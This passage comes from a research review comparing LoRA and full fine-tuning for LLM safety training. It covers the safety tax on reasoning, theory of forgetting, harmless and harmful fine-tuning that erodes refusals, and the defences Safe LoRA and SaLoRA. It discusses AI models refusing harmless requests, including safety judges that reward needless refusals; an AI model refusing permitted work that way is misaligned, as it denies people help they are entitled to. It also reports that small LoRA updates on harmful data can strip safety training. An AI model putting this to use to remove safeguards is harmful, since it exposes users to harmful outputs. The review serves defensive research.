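| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
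| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 29.6% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.1% | 45.2% | 59.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 14.5% | 74.7% | 65.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 6.1% | 73.3% | 71.0% |

The clearest evidence for LoRA comes from Llama. When trained on safety data alone, LoRA and full fine-tuning both stopped almost all attacks, but LoRA kept nearly all of the model's original ability, while full fine-tuning reduced its MMLU score to 9.3%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the drop. The test counts an answer as correct only if it starts with the right letter, and Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless instructions.

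On Qwen2.5-14B, LoRA preserved more ability but let 6.1% of attacks succeed, compared with 0.1% after full fine-tuning. LoRA may have preserved more partly because it changed the model's behaviour less, so a comparison at equal safety would be useful too. Mixing in ordinary instructions protected MMLU scores but left both models much easier to attack.

LoRA had no such clear advantage with DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning with DPO on safety data reduced the attack success rate from 40.1% to 16.0% and hardly changed the MMLU score. LoRA reduced the attack success rate only to 29.4%, though it kept a MATH-500 score of 71.6%, compared with 66.4% for full fine-tuning.

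Training safety separately also makes it easier to add protection later. Developers repeatedly look for new jailbreaks and train against them, and with full fine-tuning they may have to rebalance the safety and general data each time. Mou and colleagues added the 15 types of attack in three rounds. On Llama, supervised LoRA training reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while the MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original. Training on all the attacks at once was slightly more effective, reducing the share to 0.45%.

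A developer can distribute such an update as a small file without changing the original model. But anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the file out, unless the developer has merged the update into the weights.

Mou and colleagues got the best results on their 14B model at rank 16, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman recommend very low ranks. But the tasks differed, and starting every refusal with the same thought is probably simpler to learn than giving varied safe answers to 15 types of jailbreak. Mou and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks, so neither study shows that a rank-1 update makes a reasoning model resist jailbreaks without harming its reasoning.

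### A theory of forgetting

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain why low rank might help with a simplified model in which a single matrix W learns two linear regression tasks. The old task stands for reasoning and the new one for refusing. In each task, the useful part of the input lies in certain directions, the subspace V, and the rest is noise. The best matrix for the task is Θ, which responds only to inputs in V. The expected loss is

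$$L(W) = s^2\,\lVert P_V(W-\Theta)\rVert_F^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert P_{V^\perp}W\rVert_F^2$$

where s² is the strength of the useful part and σ² the strength of the noise. P_V keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the useful directions, and P_{V⊥} keeps the rest. The first term measures errors on the task and the second penalises the model for responding to noise.

The theory assumes that the useful directions of the two tasks are at right angles and that W is perfect for the old task when training starts. Both tasks are scaled so that a matrix of zeros has loss C on each.

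If training is unrestricted and continues to the end, W becomes Θ_new and the loss on the old task is at least C, no better than with a matrix of zeros. The model forgets because inputs for the new task contain a little noise in the old task's directions. The old weights turn this noise into errors, so removing those weights lowers the loss on the new task.

A rank-r update can't both learn the new task and remove all the old weights unless r is large enough. Its loss on the new task satisfies

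$$L_{\text{new}} \ge C\left(1-\frac{r}{\text{srank}(\Theta_{\text{new}})}\right)$$

as long as r is below srank(Θ_new), the stable rank of Θ_new. A task with high stable rank therefore needs a high-rank update. (Xue and Mirzasoleiman call this quantity the intrinsic dimension, but it isn't the number of trainable parameters measured in the RoBERTa experiments.) Once r is at least r_new, the ordinary rank of Θ_new, the loss on the old task satisfies

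$$L_{\text{old}} \le C\,\frac{r-r_{\text{new}}}{\text{srank}(\Theta_{\text{old}})} + \text{a small term}$$

This second result assumes that the noise is weak and that learning any direction of the new task lowers the loss more than removing any direction of the old one. Training then uses its rank to learn the new task first, and any remaining rank erases the strongest directions of the old task. This does less harm when the old task has a high stable rank, because each direction is then a smaller part of the task.

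For example, suppose the new task has four equally strong directions, the old task has either 100 or 1,000 equally strong ones, and the noise is too weak to affect the totals. The losses, as a percentage of C, are then:

| Rank of the update | New task | Old task, stable rank 100 | Old task, stable rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 0% | 60% | 6% |
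| Unrestricted | 0% | 100% | 100% |

This roughly matches the experiment, in which reasoning got slightly worse as the rank rose. But the theory doesn't explain why the model was less safe at rank 64, because in the theory extra rank never makes the new task harder.

The theory also describes only the end of training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's formula for gradient descent shows that, if the noise is weak, unrestricted training learns the new task long before it forgets the old one. At each step, the error in the new task's weights shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηs² and the old task's weights shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ησ², where η is the learning rate and s² and σ² belong to the new task. If these factors are 0.9 and 0.999, after 50 steps the model has learned more than 99% of the new weights and lost about 5% of the old ones, and its loss on the old task is about 0.2% of C. In this simplified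 setting, stopping early would therefore protect the old task without any limit on rank.

The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it can't show how the effect depends on the number of refusals. Real requests share many of the directions that the theory treats as separate. For example, a mathematics problem and a harmful request may both be written in ordinary English.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that their approach failed on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Under the theory, this could happen because the rank is too low for the new task, or because the existing ability depends on so few directions that even a little spare rank damages it. Nobody can read off the matrices Θ_old and Θ_new in a real network, so a developer can't use the formulas to predict whether a particular model will have this problem.

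### Overlap with the original weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used low-rank updates because full fine-tuning on refusals changed the 14B model in many directions. The stable rank of the change was about 40 to 100 in most layers, which they consider high, and earlier studies had suggested that refusal depends on only a few directions. But that is at most 2% of the maximum for a matrix about 5,000 numbers wide. Altaf's ordinary supervised update to a smaller Qwen model reached 9.7% of the maximum, so refusal training isn't the only kind that changes a model in many directions.

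They also checked whether the updates pointed along the same directions as the original weights. LoRA's updates overlapped slightly less than those of full fine-tuning in most layers. To test whether less overlap protected reasoning, they penalised overlap during training, but this made no significant difference. They then removed the parts of a finished LoRA update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of each original matrix. This made the model less safe until they enlarged the rest of the update. The adjusted update did slightly better than ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA and had mixed results in programming. If overlap were the main cause of the safety tax, reducing it should probably have helped more.

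Mou and colleagues found a larger difference, with overlap scores typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a nearly separate set of directions, where it can't interfere with other abilities. However, their measurement covers only the eight strongest directions of each matrix, out of thousands. Their proof applies only if the original matrix maps the update's input directions to zero, which a matrix of full rank never does.

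Some of LoRA's low overlap may also come from its random starting values, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any eight directions chosen in advance. This can't be the whole explanation, since LoRA updates trained on finance and programming data overlapped more than the safety update did.

Their measurements of the model's internal vectors are more informative. LoRA changed these vectors less than full fine-tuning did on harmless instructions, and more on jailbreaks. Yet its weight updates were larger in most layers. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that changes in behaviour predict forgetting better than changes in weights do.

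Other methods for reducing the safety tax don't limit rank. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, which during safety training freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning, so it is a kind of sparse update. *SAVeR$^2$* uses reinforcement learning with several automatically checked rewards, on examples of moderate difficulty. Xue and Mirzasoleiman expect LoRA to help with reinforcement learning on safety as well, but they tested only supervised training.

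### Needless refusals

Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't measure how often their models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, and good reasoning scores can't replace that test.

Needless refusals are a concern because the training data, DirectRefusal, contains no harmless requests, so a model can't learn from it when not to refuse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that fixed refusal templates lead to needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous. It also reports that training on 10 safety examples gave results close to those from 1,000, so developers may be able to use far fewer refusals.

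Some safety tests reward needless refusals. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the request is for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The judge classed a correct translation as offensive and a refusal as harmless, although many people would find the request reasonable from a language learner.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) did test for needless refusals after using its method, SafeReAct, to restore safety in models distilled from R1. It gave the models harmless XSTest prompts and searched their answers for typical refusal phrases. SafeReAct didn't make needless refusals a general problem, and the original R1 also refused most of the prompts that the treated models refused, such as requests for a political opinion.

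The same test would be easy to run on the rank-1 models. In each adapted matrix, a rank-1 update responds to only one direction of the input, which might reflect whether a request mentions drugs rather than whether it asks for help with something harmful. If so, adding harmless drug questions with helpful answers to the training data could teach the model the difference, though the update might then need a higher rank.

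## What ordinary fine-tuning erases, by size of update

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals of harmful requests even when the data is harmless. A developer who fine-tunes a model to summarise insurance claims, for example, may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests than expected. Smaller updates usually erase less general ability, but there is little evidence on whether they also weaken refusals less, because almost no experiment changes the size of the update while keeping everything else the same.

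### Refusals after harmless training

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with answers. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after one pass through the data.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
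|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The damage was uneven. Refusals on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others in every one of these runs.

Newer models can lose refusals in the same way. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA training on ordinary tasks raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instruction-following and commonsense data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment with rank-128 LoRA. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.22 after training, all well above their starting scores. Larger models can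 therefore also lose refusals, although none of these studies covers the largest commercial models of 2026.

Other results are much milder. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA on tasks whose answers a program can check. They tried ranks 16 and 64, adapted either two of the attention matrices or all matrices, and trained for five passes over the data. They then picked the saved copy with the best task accuracy, as a developer would, gave it 1,840 harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

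| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K, worked arithmetic | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| BoolQ, true-or-false answers | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| ARC, one-letter answers | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

The two alarming figures, for the Qwen models on ARC, are probably measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, these models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of those letters as unsafe. Among the other 14 comparisons, the harm rate rose in nine and fell in five, and the largest rise was under 8 percentage points. *HyperSafe* reports large increases after training on instruction-following data, which suggests that the kind of data accounts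 for part of the difference. Unlike arithmetic data, instruction data teaches a model to comply with all sorts of requests.

The measured change in safety also depends on the test. Llama 8B trained on GSM8K was safer than the original on one of the four sets of harmful requests and less safe on another. For Llama 1B trained on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth pass, while the share of requests it complied with rose. In one experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised a Llama 3B model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. The 2023 finding still describes a real risk, but fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't reliably make a model less safe.

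The number of passes may explain some of the disagreement. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered, for reasons they don't know. A developer who makes three passes over a small dataset of, say, 500 examples may stop before any recovery begins.

### General ability

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that low-rank updates preserve general ability. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Their datasets ranged from about 100,000 instruction examples to about 20 billion tokens of plain text, so none was small by the standards of the earlier cases. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Full fine-tuning generally caused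 the most forgetting, and forgetting increased with higher ranks and longer training. LoRA also preserved old abilities better than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout.

But models trained at low ranks also learned less, especially in the long runs on plain text. A model that has hardly changed will forget very little, whatever method trained it, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned the new task equally well.

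Even when models score similarly on the new task, their updates can differ. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of such models' weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions of each matrix nearly unchanged, but after LoRA some of the strongest directions were new and almost at right angles to all the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. When they shrank them after training, the model recovered some of what it had forgotten and lost little performance on the new task.

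Training fewer parameters limits a change but can also concentrate it, because a low-rank update can add a strong new direction to a weight matrix. Suppose the singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix run from 50 down to 0.1, and training adds one new direction of strength 10. That direction now ranks among the strongest in the matrix. If training instead spreads a change of the same total size evenly over all 4,096 directions, each gets a strength of only 10/√4,096, or about 0.16, and the strongest original directions barely move.

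Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs move. If so, neither the parameter count nor the new singular vectors are enough to determine how much a model forgets. Low-rank training caused less forgetting in Biderman and colleagues' runs, possibly because it changed the outputs less, but with a high learning rate it could cause as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

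Fine-tuning can also reduce general ability and refusals together. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test rated from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.68. But in most of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, task accuracy rose whether or not safety improved.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same harmless data

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measured refusals after LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained two small models on SamSum, a set of conversations with summaries, and on 100 random examples each from Alpaca and GSM8K. A fourth dataset had 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had used gradients to select because they weaken refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

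| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

The damage from fine-tuning depended more on the model than on the method. On Llama, LoRA preserved refusals almost completely, and full fine-tuning always did worse. On Qwen, both methods did serious damage, and LoRA was slightly worse on GSM8K.

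The LoRA updates weren't especially small either. They had rank 64 and covered all seven matrices in every layer, which comes to about 97 million trainable parameters on the Llama model, or 3% of the total.

The training settings make the comparison harder to interpret. LoRA trained for three passes over the data (about 75 steps on the sets of 100 examples), and full fine-tuning trained for one (about 25 steps). Both methods used the same learning rate on each model, 0.0001 on Qwen and 0.00005 on Llama. Since LoRA usually works best at about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, the shared rate was relatively low for LoRA and high for full fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues report no scores on the new tasks, so the Llama model may have kept its refusals under LoRA partly because it learned little.

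But when the training data was deliberately harmful, the same LoRA settings raised Llama's score to 4.89, higher than the 4.51 from full fine-tuning. On Qwen, too, LoRA removed refusals more thoroughly than full fine-tuning did. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* likewise found that LoRA removed nearly all refusals when a small share of the data was harmful. A restricted update can therefore be enough to undo safety training, and if it preserves refusals on harmless data, that is because the data doesn't train the model to stop refusing.

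### Ranks 4, 8 and 16 in image generators

The most direct test of rank used image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) started with versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had trained not to produce sexual or violent images. They fine-tuned these models on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs, then tested them again with harmful prompts, using two image classifiers to judge the results.

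If the harm score rises by Δ after fine-tuning, their robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

A higher score is better. By this formula, a model whose harm score doesn't change gets 0.5, so a score above 0.5 means fine-tuning made the model safer. The table shows Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four safety methods.

| Safety method | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
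| ESD | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 | 0.684 |
| UCE | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 | 0.942 |
| SPM | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 | 0.684 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.159 |

Robustness fell with every increase in rank, including on two other versions of Stable Diffusion. Alam and colleagues explain that a low-rank update can reach only a small part of the weight space, so it is less likely to disturb whatever suppresses harmful images. They expect a low rank to protect models best when the safety method has spread its changes over many layers.

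Full fine-tuning came out worst only for ESD, so the size of the update is not the whole explanation. With UCE, full fine-tuning did better than even rank-4 LoRA, although it ran for 10 to 20 passes and LoRA for one to three. Across the eleven safety methods Alam and colleagues tested, LoRA at its default setting did better than full fine-tuning on six, worse on four and the same on one.

The published scores also can't all come from the published formula. A method called SalUn had a safety score of 0.998 before fine-tuning, which by the paper's definitions is a harm score of 0.2 out of 100. Its robustness after LoRA training was 1.000. Under the formula, that requires the harm score to fall by more than 7 points, but it could fall by at most 0.2. It is therefore safer to rely on the order of the scores than to convert them into changes in harm.

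Alam and colleagues' rank comparison also omits image quality at each rank, so the rank 16 model may have learned more from the photographs than the rank 4 model did. Robustness also fell when they raised the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001 in a separate test. A higher rank and a higher learning rate may both do harm by letting the weights move further from their original values. The pattern may not carry over to language models, because an image generator that avoids certain pictures works quite differently from a language model that refuses requests.

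### The safety-capability trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study what can be proved about keeping a model safe while it learns something new. They consider mixing safety examples into the training and keeping the weights close to those of the original model.

In the first case, training minimises the loss on the new task plus λ times the loss on the safety examples. The developer usually doesn't have the original safety data, so has to use a substitute. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining drop in safety. The bound is a sum of terms that shrink as λ grows and as the substitute's prompts and answers become more like the original's.

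The cost to the new task is at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

where the sum covers only prompts x that can occur in both datasets. D̂(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the two datasets' answers to x differ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the answers to shared prompts differ by 2 on this measure. If shared prompts make up 1% of the safety data, the cost is at most 0.01. If they make up 20%, it can reach 0.2.

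Safety examples should resemble the original safety data, but they conflict with the new task's data if the two pair the same prompts with different answers. A pharmacy would face a harder trade-off than an insurer, because questions about dangerous doses resemble harmful requests and insurance claims rarely do.

Neither result includes the number of trainable parameters, which matters only through the assumption that the model can learn the right answers to all the prompts. A very small update might not be enough for this, and learning one dataset could then make the model forget the other even if no prompts overlap. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a smaller update automatically causes less forgetting.

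Qi and colleagues had already tried adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The original model got the worst score on 5.5% of harmful requests, and training on Alpaca without safety examples raised this to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The examples came from other researchers rather than OpenAI's own safety training, so under the theory, some damage should remain.

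In the second case, training may move the weights no further than a distance ε from the original model. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_s) + L_s\,\varepsilon$$

where G_s is the loss of safety, θ_s is the original model and L_s is the steepest rate at which safety can deteriorate nearby. If L_s is 0.2 and ε is 0.5, safety loss rises by at most 0.1. A rank-1 update and a full update get the same guarantee if they move the same distance. A restricted update could get a better one only if the restriction excludes the directions in which safety deteriorates fastest.

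They also derive a bound on how well the model learns the new task. The bound doesn't include ε, the limit on distance, and holds only if ε is large enough to allow a full gradient step. If ε is smaller, the guarantee is weaker.

The experiments support the general picture but don't involve refusals. They used Llama-2-7B trained on Orca, a set of general instructions answered by GPT-4, and treated Orca as if it were safety data. Substitute examples answered by GPT-4 protected the behaviour learned from Orca better than the same prompts answered by an older model. The model came closest to fully learning its new task when that task was code, which has little in common with Orca. Limiting the distance preserved the old behaviour but held back learning more than mixing in old examples did.

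### Distance, learning rate and steps

Springer and colleagues give a formula that separates distance from parameter count. Near the original model, the damage to a behaviour such as refusing is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where Δθ is the update and F, the Fisher information, gives the behaviour's sensitivity to a change in each direction. Doubling an update without changing its direction quadruples the damage. Two updates of equal length can do very different damage, depending on how much of each lies along sensitive directions.

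If the direction of an update is random, the expected damage depends only on the update's length and the average sensitivity over all the weights, not on how many parameters were trained. A small random subspace may even need a longer update. With d random directions out of n, the subspace captures only about √(d/n) of the gradient's length, so the first step has to be √(n/d) times as long for the same improvement. For 10,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, that is about 316 times as long. LoRA is less affected because it trains its directions, but the effect still helps explain why Mou and colleagues found that LoRA's safety updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers.

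Damage can grow much faster than the number of training steps. Even if the first gradient on the new task doesn't point along any sensitive direction, Springer and colleagues show that under certain conditions it starts to turn towards those directions as the weights move. The movement along them then grows with the square of the training time. Since the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows with the fourth power of time, and doubling a short run could multiply the damage by 16.

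Whether real models meet these conditions is uncertain. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity to safe answers is concentrated in few directions, but calculating how strongly the gradient turns towards them required too much computation. The Llama model scored 1.11 before LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K and 1.10 after it, although they conclude that some damage is unavoidable. The overlap between an update and the sensitive directions helped identify dangerous datasets under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA. They suspect that intruder dimensions cause this, because these change which directions are strong. The fourth-power law also describes only the beginning of training, so it is compatible with the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in later passes.

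The learning rate can matter even if the number of trainable parameters never changes. Qi and colleagues found that raising it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and using smaller batches generally made Llama-2 more harmful after training on Alpaca. More passes over the data didn't necessarily make it more harmful. They think an overfitted model may become worse at answering harmful requests, which would make it look safer without being better at refusing.

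None of these studies compares updates of different sizes at equal performance on the new task, with the learning rate tuned for each. Vishnubhotla and colleagues come closest, because they chose each copy by its task accuracy, but they don't report ranks 16 and 64 separately. A researcher could run this comparison with fairly little compute by training ranks 1, 16 and 256 and full fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, tuning the learning rate for each, and saving copies throughout training. Comparing harmful answers among copies with the same task score would show whether the smaller update loses less. Measuring the KL divergence on ordinary and harmful requests would help show why.

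## Keeping updates away from safety-related directions

How much an update damages a model's refusals depends partly on the update's direction, so a developer can restrict that direction as well as the update's rank. This requires finding the directions that matter for safety. Researchers have looked for them in the difference between two versions of a model, in the vectors a model produces for harmful prompts, and in individual weights.

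### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a correction that a developer applies after LoRA training has finished. Many open models come in two versions, a base model that only continues text and a chat model with safety training. Subtracting one from the other gives, for each adapted matrix,

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

Safe LoRA treats the columns of V as the directions in which safety training moved the matrix. From V it builds the projection

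$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

which keeps only the part of an update ΔW that lies along those directions. It then compares the update with its projected version:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W, \hat{C}\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert \hat{C}\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, so s is the cosine of the angle between them. If s falls below a threshold τ, the projected version replaces the update in that matrix. Otherwise the update stays as it is.

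Take a tiny layer with one input and two outputs. Its weights are (1.0, 0.5) in the unaligned model and (1.3, 0.9) in the aligned one, so V is (0.3, 0.4) and the projection is

$$\hat{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

With τ = 0.35, a value from the paper's experiments, three possible updates would have these outcomes:

| LoRA update | Projected update | Similarity | Update that Safe LoRA uses |
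|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.18, 0.24) | 0.60 | (0.5, 0) |
| (0.8, −0.5) | (0.048, 0.064) | 0.08 | (0.048, 0.064) |
| (−0.3, −0.4) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 1.00 | (−0.3, −0.4) |

The second update is mostly perpendicular to V, so Safe LoRA removes over 90% of its length. The third exactly reverses the safety training, restoring the unaligned weights, but Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged. Its similarity is 1 because the test gives the same result whether an update points along V or against it.

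Another problem is that the exact projection shouldn't change any update to the full-size matrices in Llama-2-7B. The adapted matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, and the difference between two of them almost certainly has full rank, so its columns span every possible output direction. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that the projection restored safety, possibly because inverting VᵀV introduces large rounding errors.

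In practice they use a formula that is about 250 times faster to compute:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

C also rescales the update, so it isn't a true projection. In the small example, it gives half of the projected update. If V had a Frobenius norm of 10 spread evenly over 4,096 directions, C would shrink every update to about 0.24% of its size. Real differences are spread less evenly, but Safe LoRA may still work mainly by deleting the update from the matrices it selects.

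The results are compatible with this explanation. After LoRA training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harm score of 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5 and an MT-Bench score of 4.54. Applying Safe LoRA to every adapted matrix brought these to 1.055 and 6.34, very close to the original model's 1.058 and 6.31. On Llama-3-8B, LoRA training raised the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 5.05. Comparing Safe LoRA with setting the update to zero in the same matrices would show whether the projection adds anything.

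### Summaries mixed with harmful examples

The more useful test is whether Safe LoRA can restore refusals while keeping a new skill. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 summarized conversations, both with and without 100 added harmful examples. They applied rank-8 LoRA to two attention matrices per layer. The summary score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The last column counts answers without a typical refusal phrase.

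| Training | Summary score | Harm score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| LoRA, summaries only | 49.6% | 1.27 | 9.7% |
| Safe LoRA, summaries only | 51.0% | 1.06 | 3.9% |
| LoRA, with harmful examples | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA, with harmful examples | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8% |

Safe LoRA changed only seven of the 64 adapted matrices here, which left most of the update intact, so the model could still summarise. Changing more matrices generally lowered the summary score. The method worked less well on Gemma, where the harm score fell only from 3.80 to 2.21 and the summary score fell from 50.0% to 46.5%.

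The right number of matrices to change depended on the data, and the researchers changed 18 with 30% harmful examples and 34 with 50%. A developer who doesn't know how much harmful material a dataset contains can't choose the number this way. There is also an unexplained difference between the harm scores for ordinary LoRA with 10% harmful examples, which are 1.53 in this comparison and 2.63 in the main experiment for what seems to be the same mixture.

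Safe LoRA also worked on a fully fine-tuned model. It reduced the harm score from 4.71 to 1.05 after the model was trained on only harmful examples. The correction therefore does not require a low-rank update, although this result, too, may come from deleting most of the update.

### SaLoRA

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, build the restriction into training. They first run the original model on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. For each adapted matrix W, they collect the input vectors as the columns of a matrix X_h and compute the outputs WX_h. The r_s strongest left singular vectors of these outputs, which form the columns of U, are the directions to protect. The fixed safety module is

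$$C = I - UU^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix. During training, the layer computes

$$y = (W - CB_0A_0)x + CBAx$$

where B_0 and A_0 are the starting values of B and A. The two extra terms cancel at the start, so the model is initially unchanged. Later, the total change to the matrix is C(BA − B_0A_0). Because UᵀC is zero, this change adds nothing along the protected directions, whatever the input.

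If the protected direction in the small example were (0.6, 0.8), the direction of V, SaLoRA would turn the update (0.8, −0.5) into (0.752, −0.564). It would reduce (−0.3, −0.4), the update that undoes safety training, to zero. Safe LoRA's projection keeps the part of an update along its safety directions, while SaLoRA removes it. Both can work because they find their directions differently, but only SaLoRA's rule blocks a direct reversal.

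Li and colleagues used 364 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench (70%) and set the safety rank r_s to 32. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, SaLoRA therefore protects less than 1% of the output directions and leaves the rest open to training.

The module made training harder, so they also changed the starting values. They take the r strongest parts of W and project their output directions onto the 32 strongest output directions for the new task's data. If Ū_r, S̄_r and V̄_r contain the strongest singular vectors and values of W, and U_t the task's output directions, the starting values are

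$$B_0 = U_tU_t^\top \bar{U}_r\sqrt{\bar{S}_r}, \qquad A_0 = \sqrt{\bar{S}_r}\,\bar{V}_r^\top$$

Without these starting values, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on common-sense questions. The preparation took 0.12 hours, and training on Alpaca took 2.98 hours. The saved file is twice as large as LoRA's because it also contains the starting values.

The table shows the share of harmful answers on the remaining 30% of AdvBench after one pass through Alpaca. Each pair gives the results for ranks 16 and 32.

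| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7 / 31.7% | 15.7 / 14.5% | 3.5 / 4.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7 / 13.8% | 10.1 / 9.4% | 2.9 / 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7 / 8.7% | 8.5 / 6.7% | 2.9 / 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5 / 71.7% | 63.0 / 66.7% | 31.7 / 36.5% |

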